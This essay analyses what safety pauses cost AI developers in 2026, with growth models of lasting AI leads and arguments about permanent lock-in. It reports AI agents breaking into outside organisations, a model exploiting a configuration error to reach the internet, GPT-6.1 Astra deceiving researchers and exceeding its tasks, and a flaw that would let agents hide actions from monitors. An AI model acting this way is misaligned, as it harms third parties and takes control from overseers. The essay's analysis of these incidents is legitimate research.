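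The change is good evidence of what Anthropic believes about racing, but poor evidence that the belief is true. Anthropic conceded in the policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that it had implemented its existing safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. It was worried about later safeguards, such as protecting its models from the most capable foreign intelligence services, which RAND considers currently impossible and likely to require government help. Anthropic also blamed two problems that would remain even if it had no competitors: a political climate hostile to regulation, and tests too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold.

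Critics and defenders disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, says earlier versions allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi thought it better to drop commitments openly than to break them quietly later, but concluded that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments. If both are right, the original pledge was weaker than it sounded.

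The original policy did influence other companies. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its announcement in 2023. Anthropic was behind OpenAI in both technology and users at the time, so its influence did not come from leading. The other companies might have written such policies anyway, because governments were asking for them. A published framework is also easy to copy. Still, this is among the few pieces of direct evidence on whether a careful developer has to lead to have influence. It suggests that leading is not necessary, at least when the practice the developer wants others to follow is easy to adopt.

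### The pauses of 2026

Both companies held back models or stopped training several times in 2026.

| Start | Developer | What it held back | For how long | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Release of Mythos | Four months | Release in June |
| August | OpenAI | Training for deployment, and its largest planned run | Two weeks for the first, until 28 August for the second | GPT-6 Astra from 3 September |
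| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
| September | OpenAI | Training and tool use of its most capable models | Under two weeks | Training resumed on 1 October |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | For good | GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks | Start planned for January |

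OpenAI's first pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a July test of their hacking skills. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. On 1 September, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for hacking in *Path to Astra*, meaning the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, less than a week after restarting its largest training run.

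Anthropic's models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, the company announced that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments.

In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped training its most capable models, cut them off from the internet, and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their isolated environments so that it could fix the flaws they found. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to the Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), but did not disclose this until 23 October. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, which both evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds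 of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI had released two other GPT-6 models the week before the cancellation. The replacement for the cancelled model, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived on 17 November, so the cancellation delayed OpenAI's best public model by roughly two and a half to seven weeks.

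Anthropic made the one large delay that it did not attribute to an incident. Its chief executive disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, that the company had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic would extend the delay if it was still dissatisfied with its security and alignment work in January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to such work and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse.

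### Why the companies stopped

Concern for the public is one possible explanation for these actions, but there are several others. OpenAI's training pauses came after its systems had escaped, when continuing would have exposed it to lawsuits, investigations and further break-ins. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company in that position has reason to pause training regardless of its views on long-run risk.

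GPT-6.1 Astra was arguably also a bad product. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or telling users what work it had done. A business that pays for an agent wants one that does what it is told and reports honestly. Where safety and quality coincide, a developer can be careful with little safety tax, so its restraint is weak evidence of what it would do if customers were happy with a dangerous model.

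Anthropic's November delay needs a different explanation, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* offers a cynical one. Anthropic went public eleven days before Amodei's essay. It had already told investors, in the risk factors of its 26 October filing, that it had put off pretraining by more than a month. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can tell when the security work is good enough. Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading.

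The blog nevertheless argues that a delay took place, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That seems right, and the early disclosure makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the delay for publicity. The scope of the delay is harder to judge. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged in his notes that smaller-scale research continued and would recover some of the lost time.

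### What the delays cost

Amodei considers six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly as long as the typical model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index. If Anthropic's research now runs about twice as fast as a year ago, as METR's figures suggest, stopping completely for six weeks would lose as much progress as stopping for nearly twelve weeks would have then.

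A delayed release can also be expensive. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison's *Quoting Dean W. Ball*, argues that developers recover a large part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. If rivals catch up eighteen weeks after the planned release date, a six-week delay removes a third of that period. The loss is smaller if the rivals are delayed too or if the extra work makes the model better.

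The Mythos delay is the best test so far of whether a developer loses its position by holding a model back, because the delay was long and has ended. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held the model back for four months, and that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Public rankings are consistent with some loss, since OpenAI led Epoch AI's index throughout those months. Yet Anthropic appears to have overtaken OpenAI in revenue that summer. The delay did not push Anthropic out of the leading group or stop its customers from spending more.

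OpenAI's reported revenue also rose steeply between mid-August and late September, the weeks of its two training pauses, though those figures are uncertain. Revenue responds slowly to a pause because customers pay for models already on sale. A company can lose customers over a pause only when its next model comes out late. Nobody can yet know how much business Anthropic will lose by postponing its training run, because the new model would not have been on sale by December even without the delay.

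Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took first place on Epoch AI's index on 9 November, after OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 and before OpenAI had a replacement ready. Careful developers fear this outcome, although no one knows how GPT-6.1 would have scored. Eight days later, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay. Google claimed that the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents.

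Investors did not treat Anthropic's November delay as a serious loss, but the rise in its share price is almost useless as a measure of what safety costs. The shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that same day, which forced some funds to buy, and investors had already known about a delay for a month.

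OpenAI has supplied a rough direct measurement of the safety tax. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring the company introduced after the July attack adds about 20% in computing overhead. If that applied to all its computing, and computing were the only thing limiting its speed, six months of work would take a little over seven. A company with a large lead in hardware could absorb this delay easily, but a smaller one might have to choose between monitoring and keeping up.

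That difference limits what can be learned from all these cases about a careful developer that is already behind. In 2026, the companies that paused had the best models, the most revenue and investors eager to put in more money. In mid-November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic had just raised $81 billion from its listing. They also paused at about the same time in August, so neither had to compete with the other working at full speed. A developer in fifth place that stopped for six weeks after an incident might lose its best staff and its next round of funding, and would probably get much less press coverage for pausing. The nearest example is a single case, Anthropic in 2022.

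### Proposals to slow down together

Companies that fear losing ground by waiting alone could all wait together. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI workers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help make a deliberate slowdown possible. They asked for preparation rather than an immediate halt. The AI Daily Brief lists press reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, describes the debate that followed over when slowing down would be prudent. News of the Hugging Face attack alarmed many of the participants.

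In his first essay on the subject, in September, Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

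This exchange is a small success for what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice puts pressure on the rest. He says he asked new recruits to tell the employers they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them, and those employers then became more interested in the practice. He says the method works best for the leading company but also works for others. But he admits that a company that stays ahead to have this influence also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the influence is not worth the added speed if even the most careful company is not careful enough. thezvi also reports that neither company has given its evaluators the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect.

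Other powerful people rejected a common slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that it was unnecessary and pointed out that his company had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. President Donald Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

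In Qi's model, companies ignore voluntary commitments when they cannot tell whether other companies are breaking them. Compulsory audits, such as those in Illinois SB 315, address that problem by having a third party check. Audits alone do not slow development, because a company can pass an audit of its procedures while training models as fast as before.

In his November essay, Amodei asked for a federal law requiring companies to assess risks before training a model as well as before selling it, and to undergo outside testing. The law would also place evaluators inside the companies and let regulators block training or deployment when safety had not kept up with capability. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence.

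Brivael Le Pogam, an entrepreneur quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that established companies with many lawyers would write such rules to keep newcomers out, and that nobody has a plan for a regulator who abuses the power to stop AI projects. The first objection is plausible, since the companies asking for regulation are the leading ones. But a rule that protects their position would also remove part of their excuse for racing.

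Amodei's most specific proposal is to delay the use of new AI models in building their successors. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, though it exempts safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading American developer to wait 60 to 90 days. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, or about one every 41 days. If each advanced the frontier, the 14-day rule would keep the newest model out of capabilities research about a third of the time. Under a 90-day rule, capabilities researchers would always be working with a model at least two generations behind the newest.

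The rule would bind all American developers, so none would lose ground to another by obeying it. But they could lose ground to Chinese developers, who Amodei estimates are at most six to twelve months behind in most cases. The 90-day wait would recur with each generation of models. If each wait delayed progress by the full 90 days and China did not also slow down, two to four waits could use up that lead. The actual loss would be smaller because research with older models would continue, but Amodei's plan still depends on some combination of export controls and an agreement with China.

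## Growth models of a lasting lead after AGI

If AGI makes economies grow much faster, American AI developers' current lead of months over Chinese ones could eventually make the United States many times richer than China. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could leave every other economy behind without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He calls the essay speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative.

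### Growth that speeds up with size

National economies have recently doubled in size about every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays ahead by the same multiple. Davidson thinks AGI could change this once machines can do physical as well as mental work. A country could then spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output, and its growth rate would keep rising. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

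He represents this kind of growth with a hyperbolic equation:

*Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)*

Here *Y₀* is the economy's starting size, *t* is time, and *k* sets the strength of the effect. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times the economy's current size, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. With *k* at 0.05 and starting sizes of 2 and 1, the two economies develop as follows:

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
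|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 8 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 9.5 | 40 | 1.90 | 21 |

The follower's growth also accelerates. It follows the leader's curve ten units of time behind, reaching size 2 at time 10. By then the equation gives the leader infinite output, which is impossible, so the equation is only a guide until growth reaches some limit. Davidson expects such limits. Once the leader has exhausted what technology can do, others would catch up, unless the leader had already used its lead to take something they could not, such as resources in space.

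### Trade and self-sufficiency

The equation treats each country as if it grew alone. Countries that trade benefit from one another's growth, so Davidson argues that the trading bloc is the right unit to compare. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If the countries that produce the other 75% traded among themselves, they would outgrow the United States. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

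Davidson thinks this is achievable. If AI multiplied American output by eight while everyone else's stayed the same, the United States would produce just over 70% of world output. He takes the multiple from Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If China's output grew eightfold instead, China would produce two-thirds of the world total. The United States could also form a bloc with the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia. Together they already produce 50.5% of world output, by his figures.

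A bloc with only a slim majority of world output needs much more growth to pull far ahead than one with a larger majority. In Davidson's equation, the leader's percentage lead grows in proportion to its own economy. A bloc with 60% of world output starts 50% ahead of the rest and must grow 18-fold to become ten times their size. A bloc with 50.5% starts only 2% ahead and must grow about 445-fold. That is nearly nine doublings, which would take more than 250 years at today's pace, or about six months if output doubled every three weeks. Davidson finds doubling times of a few weeks plausible at the limits of technology. The bloc's members would have to stay together and keep outsiders from catching up throughout.

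The next objection is that no country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and if the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson replies that a country with more than half of world output could survive without trade. If separation cut every country's output to a third, the leader would still have its majority. It could also separate gradually, or use the threat of separation to obtain trade terms that preserved its lead. With output doubling every year or faster, a few weeks of slower growth might seem a minor loss.

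This reply assumes that separation hurts everyone equally. Suppose the United States produces 60 units and the rest of the world 40. If separation cuts American output to a third and everyone else's to a half, each side produces 20 and the United States loses its majority. A supplier with a monopoly also has bargaining power. Davidson himself pointed out, in discussing the essay with readers, that ASML could wait six months and deal with whichever AI developer came second. If it did, a developer in Linden's position could recover some lost ground without skipping its tests.

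### Whether followers could copy fast enough

Davidson finds the objection that technology spreads to other countries the most convincing. Discovering a technology is harder than copying it, which helps explain why Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. To prevent copying, a leading country would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make. Each sale benefits the seller and the buyer, but it also helps the buyer's country learn to make the product itself, and the seller has no reason to take that into account. Only a government could stop such sales, and doing so would at first make its own country poorer.

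A lasting American lead is harder to achieve because most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are elsewhere, even if American AI could supply unlimited thinking. Davidson imagines AI systems teaching German workers to build better robots with their existing machines. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. If several American companies competed for this business, the German owners might keep most of the gains.

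Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power might make that effort, or the United States and its allies might do so by extending their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. He doesn't know whether either would happen, or how hard it would be to stop the spread.

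Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that diffusion would weaken without any such effort, because people leak secrets, spy and take products apart at human speed. If an intelligence explosion let one country advance at 100 times the normal pace while its rivals still needed six months to copy a new product, the leader would make another 50 years' worth of progress at the old rate before they finished, and the copy would be obsolete. Kokotajlo also expects fewer leaks, because AI systems would replace the researchers who now know the secrets, and he thinks those systems would be easier to stop from leaking than a whole industry of people.

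Davidson answered that AI would speed up copying too. A copier can learn from an existing product or published result, so there is no obvious reason why copying should speed up less than invention. He also thought that spies and hackers account for only a small part of diffusion compared with sales and publications.

Davidson and Kokotajlo were imagining different kinds of follower countries. Davidson's had powerful AI of their own or access to the leader's, while Kokotajlo's had AI that was months behind at a time when months made an enormous difference. Davidson agreed that a country months behind might copy too slowly. But he expects the software explosion to end, and followers to then obtain AI about as good as the leader's, while robots and factories still have years of growth ahead. Kokotajlo expects software and industry to grow explosively at the same time, so that the leader has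 most of the useful physical capital before anyone catches up.

Today's market gives some support to both Davidson and Kokotajlo. Several companies sell models of similar quality to customers around the world, as Davidson's argument requires. But developers also keep some of their best models for their own researchers, and if they did this throughout an intelligence explosion, followers would be in the position Kokotajlo describes.

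### Breakaway groups and single companies

The final objection in Davidson's essay is that a bloc that outgrows everyone else could later split in the same way. If 100 people each control an equal part of the economy, and 51 of them can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer that no bloc forms at all. Davidson thinks this fear might not stop them, because some people take such risks, a common ideology could hold the bloc together, and AI might help its members make promises they could not break. A single country also has a government that can forbid half its economy to break away. An alliance has no such government, yet Davidson considers the American alliance, which has the thinnest majority, the most likely to try to outgrow the rest.

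A single company would have fewer coordination problems but would need to grow much more. Davidson supposes that a company gains a monopoly on the best AI and acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, with nine months left before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To surpass that in nine months, the company would need machines that doubled their own number every month, which would give it $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that the doubling time just after AGI would be about one year. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion when the rival caught up.

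He later raised his estimate of the company's chances, arguing that the calculation should start after an intelligence explosion in software, when AI could design much better machines. He still thinks success is unlikely. The company's own government would have strong reasons to intervene, since industrial power on this scale could become military power.

Economic dominance might also give a country less control over others than the size of its economy would imply. The American economy is already many times the size of North Korea's, but the United States cannot simply dictate to a country with nuclear weapons. Davidson leaves military questions aside.

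### Feedback against diffusion

Davidson treats diffusion as an objection to a model that omits it. Sytsma includes diffusion in his equations, so one can see how strong it must be to close a gap between a leading and a following economy. He measures the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware on a logarithmic scale, where zero means the two economies are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much.

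The simplest case is one in which hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly. If *T* is the technology gap and *D* the deployment gap, then once the initial head start has faded:

*yearly change in T = pT + bD*

*yearly change in D = rT + qD*

The rates at which each gap would change by itself are *p* and *q*. Both are normally negative. The technology gap closes because knowledge diffuses, and the deployment gap closes partly because the leader's market saturates while the follower still has easy uses to find. The feedback terms are *b*, how strongly a country's AI improves as the country learns from using it, and *r*, how strongly better AI leads to wider use.

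When *p* and *q* are both negative, the gaps grow if *br* is larger than *pq*, which means that learning from deployment must outweigh diffusion and saturation. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. It does not require an intelligence explosion, because neither gap can grow without the effect of the other.

Suppose *p* and *q* are both −0.2, so that each gap would halve in about three and a half years without feedback. With feedback strengths of 0.3, *br* is 0.09 and *pq* is 0.04, so the economies diverge. If both gaps start at 1, each loses 0.2 in the first year to diffusion or saturation and gains about 0.3 from feedback. With feedback strengths of 0.1, *br* is only 0.01. Each gap loses 0.2 in the first year and gains about 0.1, so the lead fades.

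Divergence can be quite slow. With feedback strengths of 0.3, a leader that starts 10% ahead in both technology and deployment would have about four times the follower's income after 20 years. That would be a serious imbalance, but the follower would have had two decades to respond.

A shortage of hardware changes the calculation, because a country cannot run more AI than its chips, data centres and power supply allow. This might seem to hold the leader back. But a leader can spend its extra income on hardware, use the hardware to deploy more AI, and learn from the deployment. If *h* is the rate at which a hardware gap changes by itself and *m* is the strength with which extra income becomes extra hardware, the lead grows when:

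*bm > p(h + m)*

With *p* and *h* both at −0.2 and *b* at 0.3, this happens once *m* exceeds 0.08, which on Sytsma's scale means devoting roughly 8% of national output to AI infrastructure every year. He treats 10% as comparable to wartime mobilisation, and puts worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025 at a few tenths of one per cent. So a hardware advantage could sustain itself without an intelligence explosion, but with these values only through extraordinary investment.

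This is Sytsma's reason for doubting that DeepSeek's success settled the matter. Better methods can narrow the technology gap without narrowing the other two.

Slow investment delays divergence in the plentiful-hardware case but cannot prevent it. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes his assumption that AGI is a perfect substitute for human labour and finds that deploying more AI adds less to income while people remain important to production. A lead could still become decisive, but at a different time.

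### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows the true strength of these feedbacks, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader had an outside advantage that lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. Investment responded quickly to higher productivity in half the runs and slowly in the other half. Sytsma recorded whether the two economies were converging, and whether the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. To reach that ratio from an equal start, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year.

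| Head start | Converging | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the economies converged. This is because, in the equations, the strength of the feedbacks determines whether a gap grows or shrinks, and the head start only determines how large the gap is when the feedbacks take over. Harrow's six-month lead will therefore fade if leads generally fade, and even a three-month lead will grow if they compound, though it will take longer to become extreme.

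The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 2,024 runs. In 1,942 of these, or 96%, AI progress was self-reinforcing, meaning that *p* was positive and a technology gap widened by itself. Another 80 resulted from reinvestment in hardware and only two from the development flywheel. As deployment grew, flywheels usually faced a hardware shortage, after which reinvestment widened the gap instead. According to Sytsma's summary, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing AI progress and about 14.5 years without it, though some self-reinforcing runs took only three.

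### What a follower could do

Sytsma next tested two responses by the follower, starting when the leader's income was five times the follower's. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and ability to build more infrastructure. In "ecosystem containment", the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The percentages are the share of runs in which the response prevented a hundredfold gap within the 20 years.

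| Response | Self-reinforcing AI progress | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Yes | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Denial | No | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Containment | Yes | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Containment | No | 10% | 14% | 19% |

Denial fails against self-reinforcing progress because it mostly targets deployment and hardware, while the progress itself widens the gap. In cases where strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years if progress was self-reinforcing and 6.9 years if it was not.

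Strong denial worked more often when the follower began early, stopping about a quarter of the self-reinforcing cases, against 12% when it began at the fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than strength, and that an early, weak response does better than a late, strong one. His figures support this less clearly for the cases without self-reinforcing progress, where strong denial worked three times as often as weak denial when both began at the same time, and starting a strong response a little later made little difference. The percentages for these cases are also the least certain, because they come from only about 80 runs.

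A follower may also well be unable to carry out these policies. Under denial, a country with a fifth of the leader's income would have to restrict the leader's supply of chips. Today's export controls mostly work the other way round, with the leader, the United States, restricting China. A follower could impose denial only if it or its allies controlled something that the leader could not replace.

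### How the ranges shaped the results

Sytsma drew *p* uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62% of draws. In this model, the gaps always grow when *p* is positive and hardware is plentiful. Most of the divergence therefore came from the choice of range, so the shares in these simulations are not probabilities. A range from −0.50 to 0.30 would have made *p* positive in only about 38% of draws.

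A hundredfold gap was much more common in runs with self-reinforcing AI progress. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had such progress, and 1,942 of them (78%) reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 82 (about 5%) of the remaining 1,500 or so. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI progress will be self-reinforcing in this sense should therefore put the probability of a hundredfold gap at about 13%, not the 51% found across all the runs. This estimate still uses Sytsma's other ranges.

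Those ranges also favour divergence. The feedback strengths *b* and *r* can each range from 0 to 1, so midpoint values of 0.5 give a product of 0.25. The strongest possible diffusion and saturation, −0.30 and −0.36, give a product of about 0.11. Average feedback therefore outweighs the strongest opposing forces whenever hardware is plentiful. Sytsma chose the wide ranges because, as he acknowledges, these feedbacks have no empirical precedent.

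The upper limit of 0.50 for *p* has a more detailed justification, but it depends on a guess about something Davidson and Kokotajlo dispute. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software has recently improved as much as if computing power had doubled every six months. He assumes that automated research would make this four times as fast, that half of the improvement would matter for technology in general, and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up would remain after diffusion and imitation. The result is 0.53, which he rounds down. If only a tenth remained, the result would be 0.21.

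He also seems to use this number inconsistently. The calculation gives the amount by which the leader pulls further ahead each year, but in the model *p* multiplies the existing gap. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. The model understates the leader's benefit from faster research when the gap is smaller than that and overstates it when the gap is larger.

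Researchers cannot estimate *p* from METR's measurements of Anthropic, because nobody has measured the company's rivals in the same way. They would need to track the leader and the follower together and see whether the gap grows faster as it gets larger.

Catching up may also become easier as a follower falls further behind, since it has more to copy. Sytsma leaves this effect out, but notes that including it would make divergence less common and could make the gap very large but finite, rather than endlessly growing. The hundredfold figures are therefore especially sensitive to the assumption that each force keeps the same strength for 20 years.

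At the other extreme, some of the runs that he classifies as decisive produced only a small lead. In 16% to 38% of runs, depending on the head start and the speed of investment, the economies were diverging but had not reached a hundredfold gap after 20 years. In these runs the leader's income was on average only 1.3 times the follower's. A follower could probably do something about a 30% gap that had taken two decades to develop.

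Sytsma states that his results are not forecasts and that a decisive advantage is not inevitable. He built the model to find which mechanisms could make a lead last, and it does this well. But he goes further in his summary, writing that "decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions" and citing the 40% to 60% of runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Nearly all of those runs assumed self-reinforcing AI progress, which many economists would consider an exceptional assumption.

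*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the economies of China and the United States. The American lead is stable while AI assists human workers, but China gains the potential to catch up when AI becomes an independent producer, because growth then depends on how many AI agents a country has and how capable they are. This is weak evidence that China would catch up, since the result depends on China's agents continuing to multiply and improve quickly. But it is a reason not to assume that the country ahead before AGI will benefit most from it.

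### What the growth models leave out

The most serious omission for a careful developer is safety. Sytsma assumes that AGI pursues the goals its operators intend and that people can deploy it reliably, without misuse or loss of control. Under these assumptions, Harrow's early release brings more users, learning and income, while Linden's six months of testing bring no benefit because there are no flaws to find. The model can therefore show what Linden might lose by waiting, but not whether waiting would be worth it.

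Accidents could also change the economic results. If a failure forced the leader to withdraw its systems for a year, the leader would lose income and stop learning from their use, while the follower could keep running its own and learn from the leader's mistake. If both developers' systems had the same flaw, both might have to stop. Sytsma's equations do not include these possibilities, and Davidson does not consider them.

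*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a similar contest but includes safety. The follower starts six months behind and works at full speed, advancing through its own research and diffusion from the leader. Both countries' research is dangerous, and each country's knowledge of safety reduces the danger from its own work. Arriving first can improve safety if the winner can then end the danger in both countries, for instance through a defensive intervention, as the model assumes at one point. But a leader that arrives sooner by neglecting safety research makes its own work more dangerous until then.

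## Arguments that an early outcome could become permanent

A country with a hundred times its rival's income could still lose its position later, as past empires have. Sytsma's simulations cover 20 years, while long-run lock-in lasts at least millions of years. Anyone who infers long-run lock-in from these simulations has to explain why the forces that displaced earlier leaders would no longer do so.

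Finnveden and colleagues give the most detailed explanation. They think people could make many different arrangements last for millions or even trillions of years, so early events may decide which one does. They contrast this with four other views of the far future: that humanity will soon die out, that evolution will fill space with whatever reproduces best, that moral reflection will lead everyone to the same goal, and that the future will always be unpredictable. Early choices matter little under the first three views, because every path ends in the same place, and nobody can foresee the effects of those choices under the fourth.

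### How an institution could last for millions of years

One argument for permanence is that, if AGI is developed, an institution could preserve a detailed account of its goals, carry them out competently, and stop anything from disrupting it.

Preserving the founders' goals is the easiest part of making an outcome permanent. Written laws and scriptures record too little of what their writers thought to settle many later questions, such as what the Bible's writers would have said about genetic engineering. An AGI system that had studied its founders' views at length could answer such questions, as could a whole-brain emulation, which is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain.

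Computers can also correct their own copying errors. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a 1% chance of going wrong in a year, and a machine resets all the copies to the majority value every year. With three copies, the majority will be wrong about once in 3,400 years, and with nine, about once in 80 million years. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would have to keep them far apart.

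Carrying out the goals is harder, because nobody yet knows how to build AGI that reliably pursues the goals its makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face an easier version of this problem, because it would need only human-level AI, could spend as much as it liked on checking the AI, and would not have to compete with less careful developers.

The AI's values might still drift as it learned about the world. To prevent this, the institution could restart an original copy whenever a difficult case arose, or give several copies the same evidence in different orders and compare their answers. If some argument kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could preserve even a confused set of values by keeping its AI systems away from that argument, or by stopping philosophical inquiry altogether.

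MacAskill imagines a dominant power that trains an AGI to enforce a constitution and puts it in charge of military and police AI. Restarting the original copy of the AGI to interpret that constitution would be like asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, what the American constitution means.

The third part concerns disruption from outside. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation. At that rate, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving a million years of natural disasters. An AI institution should do better, because it would not catch diseases or depend on crops.

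People are a more serious threat, but a dominant institution could assign an AI to watch each of them. Finnveden and colleagues use a 2022 price of about $10 an hour for computing power comparable to a human brain, which would put the cost at nearly $88,000 per person per year. If computing continued to get 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade, as they report it has, the cost would fall to between about $300 and $15,000 after ten years. They suspect that much less surveillance would be enough, provided the institution could stop people from building powerful weapons or leaving for space without permission.

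Finnveden and colleagues consider the first and third parts solid. They are less sure of the second, because they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years by giving up growth and new technology. They also think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens.

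Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone will build it or that it would be possible as soon as AGI arrived. They also accept that early events may not matter much, because most people might refuse to create something they could never change, or might agree about what is good after enough reflection.

They also say little about speed. They assume an institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, for example because a large majority of the world's powers agreed to set it up. Such an agreement would not require any developer to be ahead. Harrow's release date matters to this argument only if an early lead can produce that dominance, and the growth models do not settle whether it can.

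### Turning a short lead into a long one

MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to make one country or alliance far more powerful than the rest. He argues that competition between countries, companies and ideologies has driven much of history's change, so a power without rivals might change much less. Its leaders would have strong reasons to secure their position at a time when dangerous weapons and persuasive ideologies might appear within a few years. If new medicine let them live indefinitely, they would also have much longer to enjoy their power.

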